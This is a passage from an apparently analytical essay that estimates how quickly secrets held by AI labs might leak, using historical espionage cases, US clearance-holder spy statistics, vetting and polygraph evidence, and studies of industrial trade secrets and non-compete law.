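Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets in New York in 1944, believing that no country should have the bomb to itself. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but got no confession, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables. Soviet scientists could compare Hall's account with Fuchs's and be more confident that neither was an American deception.

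The cases of Greenglass and Seborer show how much a technician could learn. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), the article that brought Seborer's case to light, reports that Greenglass machined models of the explosive lenses that focused the implosion. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, an American communist lawyer who had been the go-between for Seborer and a Russian, wrote a note saying that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb." He showed it to a comrade who was secretly an FBI informant, then burned it. After the article appeared, the New York Times suggested that Seborer probably knew more than the other three known Los Alamos spies. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, disagrees in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020), having searched the laboratory's classified records and concluded that Seborer had only a limited view of the project. Seborer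 knew the firing circuit well, something about test instruments, and perhaps the general idea of implosion. Needleman's note is hard to reconcile with the records, but the records are better evidence of what Seborer could have known. They suggest that job boundaries did limit a technician even in the project's most open laboratory.

Koval got around the compartments through an ordinary support job. Born in Iowa, he had moved to the Soviet Union with his family and trained with Soviet military intelligence before returning to the United States in 1940. The US Army then drafted him and, because of his technical education, sent him to Oak Ridge. He measured radiation there, so he could go almost anywhere on the site. A colleague quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* called him one of the very few people with access to the entire program there. In June 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton,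 where the project made the initiator, a small device containing polonium that starts the chain reaction at the right moment. In February 1946 Soviet military intelligence received a report from Koval on how to manufacture polonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

In 2007 the Russian Defense Ministry's newspaper reported that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb followed Koval's recipe. The ministry was honoring him as a hero at the time, so it had reason to overstate his contribution. Koval had left the United States in 1948, years before the FBI opened a file on him.

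Until 1995, the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos. A third became known that year and a fourth in 2019, so four is best treated as a minimum.

### How much time the Soviets saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) describes it as similar to Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In October 1946, American intelligence had expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and its later estimates leaned toward the end of that range.

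Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that spying saved it two to three years. Some experts credit Fuchs's information with saving one to two years, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and a report from the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for the spies together. These figures are informed judgments about what would have happened without the spying, and they are not fully independent of one another.

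Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the saving was so clear, because Soviet scientists did not trust the stolen material and repeated much of the work to check it. He accepts that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty. But checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and the Soviets learned which approaches had failed. A saving of one to three years seems likely. The United States held its monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years, so even one year is large by comparison.

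Espionage could not shorten every step. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. The country also had strong schools of physics and chemistry that could use the stolen information.

### General outline or technical detail

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of the project that the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written at Groves's request. Groves expected former employees and journalists to start talking, and wanted an approved text to set the limit of what they could say. The Smyth Report described the main sites, the physics of fission and the methods of producing bomb material, but left out implosion.

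Groves thought the valuable secrets were the most technical ones. Critics in the government replied that a rival would save years just by knowing which general methods had worked. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* takes a view close to Groves's, calling the Smyth Report brilliantly misleading because it dwelt on the relatively simple physics instead of the harder problems of making the bomb.

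Soviet use of the report supports the critics. The Soviet government translated it and distributed it widely. Very few Soviet scientists could see material from spies, but thousands of newly assigned engineers could read the published report to learn which problems they would have to solve. Gordin concludes that in the circumstances of the late 1940s the critics were more right than wrong.

Small deletions also failed. After the first edition, the censors removed a remark that certain fission products had almost stopped the Hanford reactors from working. In 1948 the American scientist Arnold Kramish studied the Russian translation and concluded that its editors had compared the editions and noticed the remark, so the deletion had drawn their attention to it. *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*, a blog post by voiks on the report's Russian readers, quotes his finding.

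Still, the first Soviet bomb followed the design from Fuchs, which the report did not contain. The report's outline helped the Soviets organize an industry, while a small group of designers learned what to build from the details Fuchs supplied. An AI lab that publishes a technical report on a new model is betting, as Groves did, that readers cannot do much with the outline alone. That bet is riskier when a rival already has the engineers and the chips.

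### Bletchley Park

At Bletchley Park, an estate northwest of London, Britain's wartime codebreakers read German military messages enciphered with Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the substitution for each letter at every keystroke. Their success was easier to leak than any bomb design, because one sentence to the right person could reveal it. If Germany had received convincing evidence that Britain was reading its messages, it could have changed its machines and procedures, and Britain would have lost the source.

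Bletchley Park's staff grew from a couple of hundred in 1939 to roughly 9,000 in early 1945, counting the outlying stations. They worked in separate sections that seldom discussed their work with each other. For army and air force messages, Hut 6 broke the ciphers and Hut 3 translated and interpreted the results. The women who ran the codebreaking machines often did not know what the messages contained. Field commanders received the intelligence through special liaison officers and could act on it only if Germany could attribute the action to another source. Before attacking a convoy, for example, the British might send an aircraft to "discover" it.

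Germany never discovered that Bletchley Park had broken its cipher, though it came close. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected several times that the cipher was compromised, but his experts assured him it was sound. In February 1942 the U-boat fleet added a fourth wheel to its machines as a precaution, and Bletchley could not read its main Atlantic traffic for most of the rest of the year.

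John Cairncross, a Soviet agent with excellent German, joined Hut 3 at Bletchley Park in 1942 and smuggled out decrypted messages, including material on German plans before the battle of Kursk in July 1943. Hut 3 produced the finished intelligence, so he didn't need to understand how the ciphers were broken. British investigators began to suspect him in 1951 and obtained a confession in 1964, and the public learned of his spying in 1979. The secret survived his betrayal because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and had good reason to protect the source.

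The veterans' silence after the war is even more remarkable. The British public learned the story mainly from F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, although Polish and French books had told parts of it earlier. Ten thousand people keeping quiet for 29 years comes to 290,000 person-years. Even at the lowest leak rate that Grimes derived from exposed scandals, they would have had only about a 30% chance of keeping the secret that long.

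### Three programs of the Cold War

In 1958 the United States began Corona, a program of satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. The government presented the early launches as a scientific program called Discoverer. The spying did not stay secret for long, and by 1962 Soviet diplomats were trying to have the United Nations ban spying from space. In 1964 farmers in Venezuela found a stray capsule. The last Corona satellite flew in 1972. President Carter admitted in 1978 that the United States used photographic satellites, but the government did not release Corona's images and technical history until 1995.

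The F-117, an attack aircraft that radar could barely detect, had a similar history. The Air Force ordered it from Lockheed in late 1978, based it in the Nevada desert and flew it only at night. Pilots commuted by air each week from Las Vegas without telling their families what they did. The press wrote about a stealth fighter for years, and in 1986 a toy company sold a popular model of one, but the model had smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat panels. When an F-117 crashed in California that year, the Air Force sealed off the area and removed the wreckage. It announced the aircraft in November 1988, largely because it wanted to fly the F-117 by day.

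Part of the theory behind the F-117 had never been secret. A Lockheed engineer found the mathematics for predicting radar reflections in a paper that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962. The Soviet authorities had seen no military value in it.

The British discovery of public-key cryptography is closer to an algorithmic insight. Traditional ciphers require the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was not necessary in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, which relied on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ told its American counterpart and few others.

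Nobody is known to have leaked the idea, but GCHQ had it to itself only briefly. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same principle in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997, though by then the secrecy concealed only who had been first.

### Comparing the programs

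The table separates the bomb design at Los Alamos from the rest of the Manhattan Project because the two had very different rules. The headcounts for Corona and the F-117 are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Secret | People involved | Compartments | From whom it held, and for how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project as a whole | About 485,000 hires by August 1945 | Strict | Germany, Japan and most of the public, about 3 years | US announcement after Hiroshima |
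| Plutonium bomb design | A couple of thousand at Los Alamos | Loose among scientists | Germany and Japan until the war ended; the Soviet Union, less than a year | Soviet spies |
| Reading of Enigma | About 9,000 at the peak | Strict | Germany, over 5 years; the British public, over 30; not the Soviet Union | Veterans' books in the 1970s |
| Corona satellites | Probably thousands | Strict, with a public cover story | Technical details, 37 years; the basic fact, only a few | Official release in 1995 |
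| F-117 aircraft | Probably thousands | Strict, at a remote base | Appearance and performance, about 10 years | Official announcement in 1988 |
| Public-key cryptography | Three inventors and a small circle | Very small group | Outside researchers, about 6 years | Independent discovery |

Smaller programs were not consistently better at keeping secrets. The Manhattan Project hired half a million people, yet as far as anyone knows, Germany and Japan learned nothing useful from it. A handful of mathematicians at GCHQ had public-key cryptography to themselves for only a few years. What workers knew mattered more than how many there were. Nearly all of the Manhattan Project's workers could have told a spy only about a building site or a row of dials.

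The number of years each secret lasted is even harder to interpret. Governments revealed three of these secrets on purpose, so the dates show how long officials wanted secrecy, not how long they could have kept it. Secrets that lasted a long time had also often stopped mattering. For example, the details of Corona's cameras were still secret 23 years after the last one flew.

Compartmentalization fits the record better, since the plutonium bomb design had the loosest rules and spies obtained it soonest. But it was also the secret Moscow wanted most, and Fuchs would have known it under any rules that let the laboratory function. The comparison does support the narrower point that the most damaging spies either worked where knowledge came together, as Fuchs did in the Theoretical Division and Cairncross in Hut 3, or had a job that crossed compartments, as Koval did. Machinists and technicians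 who saw less of the work could give away less. In an AI lab, system administrators and others with full access hold positions similar to those of the most damaging spies.

Who the adversary was seems to have mattered at least as much as the security rules. The Soviet Union penetrated both wartime programs because several able people in Britain and the United States believed in its cause, and because investigators watched it, as an ally, less closely than they watched Germany. German intelligence had few such sympathizers inside the laboratories.

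The six secrets differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes. Like Grimes's three scandals, they exclude secrets that are still kept, which makes secrecy look harder than it is. They also exclude thefts that nobody has discovered, which has the opposite effect. For example, a historian filling in the row for the plutonium bomb before 1995 would have missed Hall, Seborer and probably Koval.

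### Why a company is different

A company would struggle to copy the conditions these programs worked under. The Manhattan Project's official history says that people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and posters constantly warned against loose talk. AI researchers may believe strongly in their employer's mission, but their country is not asking them to protect its soldiers, and some may think that the public or another lab should have the information.

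The Army also had powers that no company has. Its censors checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines and asked editors not to mention uranium. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to follow suspects, and the bodyguards it gave to leading scientists could also report on them. It could even decide where some suspects lived and worked after they were dismissed, which a company cannot do. When investigators suspected employees at Berkeley, the laboratory dismissed them and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could keep watching. The Army sent one man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory, a reserve officer, to northern Canada and then to the Pacific, and agents confiscated the secret papers in his baggage. This was very probably Clarence Hiskey, a chemist whom The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes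 as a Soviet source who was never indicted.

Even with these powers, the Army made exceptions for talent. Its investigators advised against trusting Oppenheimer because of his communist associations, but Groves ordered his clearance anyway because he considered him essential. AI labs that compete for a small number of leading researchers will face the same pressure to make exceptions. Those researchers can also leave for a direct competitor, whereas a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944 had no rival bomb project in the country to join.

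## How often people with security clearances spy or leak

A few famous programs cannot show how often an ordinary trusted employee gives a secret away, because that requires counting both the people who leaked and the much larger number who could have. The United States comes closest to having both counts. Its government gives millions of people security clearances, which let them see classified information after a background check, and a Defense Department research center keeps a list of Americans known to have spied.

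### The 209 known spies

The department founded the center, called PERSEREC, in 1986, the year after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union for 17 years. The center's fourth report on the subject, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people who spied or tried to. Researchers found them through press reports, biographies and other public sources. Courts convicted most of them, but the list also includes people who defected, killed themselves or bargained for a lesser charge, if the evidence of spying was clear. Of the cases, 186 were classic espionage, in which someone passes government secrets to a foreign power. Most of the other people leaked to the press, broke export laws or acted as undeclared foreign agents.

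Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209, loyalty to another country or cause for 52, and resentment, usually about work, for 27. Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began in the 1980s but only 37% of those who began later, when loyalty to another country or cause accounted for nearly as many. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980.

About 58% volunteered, which supports the model in which risk rises in proportion to the number of people who know the secret.

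Leaks are not fully independent, because one bad hire can make several other people more likely to leak. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the 87 people on the list who did not volunteer. Walker's ring came to include his brother, his son and a Navy friend.

The authorities stopped 54 would-be spies before they had passed anything, often because they had contacted an embassy that the FBI was watching. Such failures were most common in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets for quick cash.

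### Dividing spies by clearance holders

Of the 209 people on the list, 138 held a clearance when they began spying. The list covers 69 calendar years, so an average of two cleared people a year started spying and were later discovered.

The number of clearance holders is hard to establish. The Defense Department had 4.3 million in 1985 and 2.1 million in 2000, according to Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002). A later official estimate for the whole government was 2.4 million, but it left out some intelligence staff, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that no government office had an accurate tally. Proper counts were much higher, with 4.9 million holders in October 2012 (FAS, *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*). The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.2 million in 2015 (FAS, *Security-Cleared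 Population Continues to Shrink*). It was 4,243,937 on October 1, 2019, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

Two new spies a year among 4 million clearance holders is a rate of 0.5 per million a year. The uncertainty about the number of holders hardly matters here, since 2.4 million would give 0.8 per million and 5.1 million would give 0.4. The rate was higher in the 1980s, when fifty cleared people on the list began spying. That is about 1.2 per million a year, using the Defense Department's 1985 total for the whole decade.

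Many clearance holders know little that anyone would pay for. In 2019, ODNI found that 1.3 million of the 4.2 million clearance holders had no current access to classified information. People cleared for Top Secret are a better comparison for a lab's researchers. They made up about a third of clearance holders in 2015, but accounted for 26 of the 37 cleared spies who began spying after 1989. That is roughly 0.7 new spies per million Top Secret holders a year, about five times the rate for people with lower clearances. Top Secret holders may spy more often because what they know is worth more, or they may be caught more often because investigators watch them more closely.

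The rate of 0.5 per million greatly understates the risk of losing a secret, because it counts only deliberate spying that investigators discovered and the government allowed to become public. At that rate, 5,000 people could know a lab's secret for three years with less than a 1% risk of it getting out.

### Rates that count carelessness

The Manhattan Project's 1,500 recorded leak cases give a far higher rate. Wellerstein puts the project's peak employment at 125,310 people. If it had employed that many for three full years, or about 376,000 person-years, the rate would be about 4,000 cases per million people a year. The average staff was smaller, which would raise the true rate, but some of the people who talked, such as the ministers, did not work for the project, which would lower it.

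The Manhattan Project's leak rate was about 8,000 times the rate for caught spies, but the two rates cover different conduct. The Army investigated gossip, while PERSEREC lists only people against whom there was evidence of a serious crime. The gap therefore doesn't mean wartime workers were that much less trustworthy than today's clearance holders.

Modern figures show the same gap when they include carelessness. The agency overseeing defense contractors documented 815 security violations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Congress's audit office, GAO (2026). Nearly 60% were "data spills," in which classified information ended up on a system not approved to hold it, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. About 1.03 million contractor staff were eligible for access in 2019, the latest year with a comparable count, which gives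 roughly 790 violations per million people a year. That is about 1,600 times the rate for caught spies. Few of these violations would have exposed information to an adversary, and inspectors presumably missed many others.

The rate of leaks to the press falls in between. From 2005 to 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, according to Herbig. That is about 31 a year, or 6 to 13 per million clearance holders, since 2.4 million to 4.9 million people held clearances around that time. The Justice Department opened 26 investigations, identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them, so a count of convictions would greatly understate how often people leaked in those years.

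### Spies who go undetected for years

By the dates in Herbig's list, the median time from first act to arrest was about two years, but 36 of the 209 people spied or stayed free for at least ten years. Three of the most damaging spies show how this can happen.

Walker began spying in January 1968, and the FBI arrested him in May 1985. His wife had known for years and had gone with him to drop off material for the Soviets before she reported him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who betrayed the agency's sources in the Soviet Union, spied for nearly nine years, from April 1985 to February 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI started in 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. He worked in counterintelligence, which is responsible for catching spies. American investigators identified him by buying his file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

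The count of spies in a given year can rise long afterward as more cases are discovered. Herbig and Wiskoff's 2002 figures showed 35 Americans known to have been spying or trying to spy in 1985, the peak year. The 2017 list adds at least ten people who had begun by the end of 1985 but whose cases surfaced after the earlier count. They include Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who worked for Cuba with his wife Gwendolyn for about three decades, and Dongfan Chung, who began passing information to China in 1979. For the same reason, the number of people known to have begun spying since 2005 is probably an undercount.

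Some cases never become public. Herbig and Wiskoff note that classified government records include more spies than their own list, and that officials sometimes decide not to prosecute because a trial would reveal secrets. The government became much more willing to prosecute in the late 1970s, which explains part of the apparent surge of spying in the 1980s.

Nobody knows how many spies remain undiscovered. The lag before detection shows that the most skilled spies are the most likely to be missing from the count, since an amateur who phones a monitored embassy may be caught within a day.

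### More documents and wider access

In the first decades covered by PERSEREC's list, spies usually took original papers out or photographed them. Electronic files made up 3% of the known means of passing information among people who began spying before 1980, and 28% among those who began after 1989.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, took more than 700,000 documents in 2010. Manning copied them onto discs disguised as music CDs and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. Earlier leakers had given away between a few and several hundred documents, according to Herbig. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency, used software that automatically searched the agency's network. By one estimate, he downloaded 1.7 million documents.

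Under the rules for classified information, neither Manning nor Snowden should have been able to see so much. Access requires a clearance, a signed promise of secrecy and a need to know the particular information. The first two are easy to check, but for the third, someone has to decide, document by document, what each employee's job requires. Manning worked on the security of military operations near a base in Iraq but could also read diplomatic cables from embassies around the world on the same network. A systems administrator like Snowden needs broad access to keep the machines running, even if he has no reason to read the files on them.

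The pattern recurred in 2022 and 2023, when Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified reports on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. His superiors had caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet.

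Digital storage has therefore increased the damage from one leak more clearly than it has increased p. It also weakens compartments, because one person whose login works everywhere can take every part of a divided secret in an evening.

These three leakers were caught much faster than Hanssen largely because their leaks became public. Manning confided in a hacker who told the authorities, and Snowden identified himself. An employee who quietly gave the same files to a foreign service would not have alerted the authorities in these ways.

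### Evidence on vetting, polygraphs and monitoring

Background checks look for debt, drug use, criminal records, foreign ties and similar warning signs. About 80% of the 150 spies whom Herbig and Wiskoff studied had shown at least one, but many loyal people do too. If one cleared person in a million starts spying each year, then even when a warning sign makes spying ten times more likely, almost everyone who shows it will be innocent.

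Checks before hiring also come too early to catch most spies, who decide to spy only later, often after money troubles or a personal crisis. Repeat checks have not done much better. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who gained or kept clearances while they were already spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. Vetting may still keep out many unsuitable people, but nobody can measure how much those applicants would have spied.

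Polygraphs record breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Ames passed two of these tests while he was working for Moscow. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the research and considered an example of ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, while a test that failed only about 40 innocent people would catch just two spies. Polygraphs may still deter some people or prompt confessions, but the council concluded that they were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

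Colleagues often notice more than any test reveals. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, came under suspicion because coworkers noticed that he kept seeking documents unrelated to his job. But people are reluctant to report a colleague. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany, recalled that people twice walked in on him photographing classified documents, apologized for disturbing him and left.

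Newer systems automatically search credit, police and other records between periodic checks. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported that the government had missed its December 2014 target for covering staff in its most sensitive positions, though the Defense Department had tested the approach on about 100,000 people. A broader reform of vetting began in 2018, but GAO (2025) found serious reliability problems in the data that agencies submit, which makes it hard to tell how well the process works. GAO also reported that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between 2022 and 2025.

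Computer monitoring also has a discouraging record. After Manning's leak, a 2011 presidential order led agencies to set up programs to watch for insider threats on their networks. Snowden began downloading documents about six months later. The government may have stopped other thefts without announcing them, so these failures do not prove that monitoring is useless, but they show that the existence of an official program is weak evidence that anyone will notice a large download.

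### A range for p

The table puts the rates on one scale. It includes the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where a couple of thousand people worked for a little over two years before the war ended.

| What the count includes | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Known spies with clearances, 1947–2015 | 0.5 |
| Known spies with Top Secret clearances, 1990–2015 | 0.7 |
| Press leaks that agencies referred for investigation, 2005–2009 | 6–13 |
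| Recorded violations at defense contractors, 2025 | About 790 |
| Known spies at wartime Los Alamos | At least 800 |
| Recorded Manhattan Project leak cases | About 4,000 |

For a secret that rivals and foreign states badly want, a defensible range for p is 10 to 1,000 per million, or 0.00001 to 0.001. The bottom of the range is a little over ten times the rate for known Top Secret spies, which allows for spies who are never caught, and is close to the rate for press leaks. The top is slightly above the rate at Los Alamos. That case is extreme because a superpower's intelligence service had willing sympathizers there, but a leading lab has to consider that sort of attack. Grimes's estimates from exposed scandals, 4 to 245 per million, overlap with most of the lower part of this range.

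The middle value of 100 per million is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the estimated risk depends heavily on which value is used. A team of 500 that must keep a secret for three years has a 1.5% chance of a fatal leak at the bottom of the range, 14% in the middle and 78% at the top. If the team doubles every eight and a half months, the risk rises to 9% at the bottom, 60% in the middle and nearly 100% at the top.

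Weights and insights probably belong in different parts of the range, because deliberate theft matters most for weights, while p for an insight also depends on how often a careless disclosure gives a competitor the essential idea. If employees talked as often as the Manhattan Project's leak cases suggest, and one disclosure in ten gave the idea away, carelessness alone would add 400 per million to p. If only one in a thousand did, it would add 4 per million.

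A lab's rate could be higher than the government's for several reasons. A lab cannot threaten most leakers with the long prison terms that spies face, and it has no counterintelligence service watching the people who might buy its secrets. Its technical staff are also far more likely to know something valuable than the millions of people who hold clearances. Labs also recruit from all over the world. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, foreign services had recruited about two-fifths of the spies who had relatives or other close ties abroad, compared with 6% of those without such ties. This suggests that a foreign service would look for recruits first among employees with such ties, though it does not show that those employees are less loyal.

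Other differences favor the lab. Many of the Americans who sold secrets were in debt, while senior AI researchers are highly paid and often own shares that would lose value if a rival caught up. A lab can log every attempt to copy a weights file, which the Navy could not do with Walker's key lists. If an insight stays useful for only a year, an employee who turns against the company in the third year has much less to sell.

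## Trade secrets in ordinary companies

An AI lab is more like a chemical company or a chipmaker than a wartime laboratory. Such companies protect their secrets with contracts, locked doors and trade-secret law. In the United States, that law covers information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it allows a competitor to discover the secret independently or by taking apart a product it has bought.

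### How soon rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield published the best-known measurement in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He asked 100 American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries, all active in research, how soon their rivals learned of their work. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year of its development, they generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked. Development often took three years or more, so a rival had a better than even chance of hearing about a project before it was half finished.

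Information leaked in different ways in different industries. In some, engineers changed jobs often, met at conferences and asked one another for advice. In others, suppliers and customers passed information along, or rivals studied patent applications and took products apart. Some firms hardly tried to keep secrets because they thought it was futile. Mansfield's averages therefore include secrets that firms barely protected, and they depend on what firms believed their rivals knew. A lab that works hard at secrecy might keep its secrets for longer than a year.

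A rival who knows how a product works still has to build it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner's *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) found that imitating 48 new products took, on average, about 70% of the time and 65% of the money that the originals had taken. Even so, rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. An AI method may be much quicker to imitate than a drug or a machine, because an engineer who already has the chips can sometimes test an idea by changing a few lines of code.

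*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study based on citations, gives longer delays. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after someone has learned of the work, used it and published the result, so these figures do not contradict Mansfield's.

### What research managers trust

For the Yale survey, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business to rate how well different methods protect an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The managers described their industry rather than their own firm, so that they could answer without revealing company practices. In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh ran a similar survey of nearly 1,500 industrial laboratories, known as the Carnegie Mellon survey. They asked what share of recent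 innovations each method had protected effectively. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) reports the results.

| Means of protection | Yale, processes (out of 7) | Yale, products (out of 7) | Carnegie Mellon, processes | Carnegie Mellon, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.1 | 5.4 | 38% | 53% |
| Patents against copying | 3.5 | 4.3 | 23% | 35% |
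| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 | 31% | 43% |

In the Yale survey, secrecy protected processes better than products. Levin and colleagues explain that a company can keep a process inside its own factory, but it has to advertise a product and hand it to customers, who may secretly be rivals. In the Carnegie Mellon survey the gap had disappeared, and secrecy had risen from the bottom of the list of ways to protect products almost to the top. The two surveys used different questions, which may explain part of the change. Firms may also have become better at hiding products before launch.

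More recent evidence is less useful for AI labs. Lab Manager's *U.S.-located businesses report on how important protecting intangible assets is* describes a pilot survey for 2008 in which businesses most often rated trademarks and trade secrets as important, ahead of copyrights and patents. But these ratings don't show whether the businesses could keep their trade secrets.

Averages also hide large differences between industries. In 38 of the 130 lines of business in the Yale survey, managers gave secrecy for processes a mean score of 2.8, compared with about 4.6 in the other 92. Managers rated their own independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, at 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Hiring the rival's researchers scored about 4, and talking to them scored 3.6. The score for hiring was 2.7 or less in the lowest fifth of industries and 5.0 or more in the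 highest fifth.

### Engineers who trade know-how

Firms deliberately share much of what passes between them in conversation. Von Hippel's best example, in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), was the American steel minimill, a plant that melts scrap in an electric furnace. He interviewed managers at eleven minimill companies, and ten of them reported routinely trading proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the information seemed useful but not vital to his own firm, and would expect a similar favor later. Some companies even trained a competitor's workers free of charge.

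Top managers knew about the trading and approved of it because they got valuable information in return. They also thought they could keep something back if they really wanted to. One generally open company kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, because no other minimill could make a particular shape. It apparently lost the secret when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which made its sales department furious.

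Quanex, the one company that did not trade, barred visitors from its plants and believed this worked. Other companies found it hard to hide anything visible on a plant tour, because suppliers came to repair equipment and customers to inspect quality. Von Hippel's early interviews suggested that trading was common among aerospace firms but rare among makers of powdered metals.

AI researchers could form such a network, since many studied together, have worked at the same companies and attend the same conferences. The minimill engineers usually judged correctly which know-how was vital, but a secret that hundreds of people share is safe only if all of them judge correctly. People who solve technical problems may also value a method differently from people who sell the result, as happened with the rolling technique.

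### Who gets sued

Trade secret lawsuits identify whom the owner blames. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) covers several hundred written decisions. The accused was a current or former employee in 59% of the 2008 cases and a business partner in 31%. For 1950 to 2007, the shares were 52% and 40%. In the same group's later study of state appeals courts, the accused was an employee in 77% of cases and a business partner in 20%.

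The figures support the AI security experts who ranked insiders as a leading concern, but they also overstate insiders' share of thefts, because a company can only sue someone it has identified and can bring before a court. It usually knows a departing engineer's name and new employer, but it may never learn who broke into its network, and it can do little about a foreign intelligence service. Companies also settle many disputes before a judge writes an opinion, send others to private arbitration, and sometimes don't sue because a lawsuit would alarm investors or reveal more of the secret.

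Court records also cannot provide a leak rate, because many accusations fail and nobody has counted the employees with access to trade secrets. For every identified case, there may be many unidentified ones in which an engineer simply remembered something and used it.

### Job changes and California law

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for a fixed time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872. Its courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure." Judges in some other states may use this doctrine to block a move because the employee could not help using the old employer's secrets in the new job. A California employer can still sue someone who takes files or discloses a secret, but usually only after the person has joined the competitor.

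The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology cluster around Boston, where companies could enforce non-competes. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) gives his argument some statistical support. It found that college-educated men in the valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the average for such workers in the cities studied. Mobility was also high in computer clusters elsewhere in California, but not in the state's other industries, so the law alone cannot explain the valley's high mobility.

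Michigan provides a cleaner test because its legislature began allowing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, while revising other laws. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that job changes among inventors fell afterward by about 8% relative to states that still did not enforce non-competes. Such agreements therefore slow the movement of knowledge but do not stop it.

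Employees who leave may also found a competitor. *Knowledge diffusion through employee mobility* describes how employees of established makers of rigid disk drives used some of their employers' know-how to start many of the industry's new companies. In its economic model, employees accept lower wages at a company where they can learn something valuable. The company can therefore get some benefit in advance from knowledge it expects to lose.

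Companies can also discourage departing employees from using what they learned. A study of the semiconductor industry by Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, as summarized by the technology-policy organization SSTI, found that a reputation for suing over patents significantly reduced how much of a company's knowledge its former employees used at their next job. This is harder to do with an unpatented training method, because a rival can use it on its own computers without outsiders seeing it.

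Most leading American AI labs are in California. A lab in London has more room to restrict departures to competitors, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed non-competes of up to a year on some of its British staff. Keeping someone on full pay for a year is expensive, but that year covers much of the time a typical insight stays valuable.

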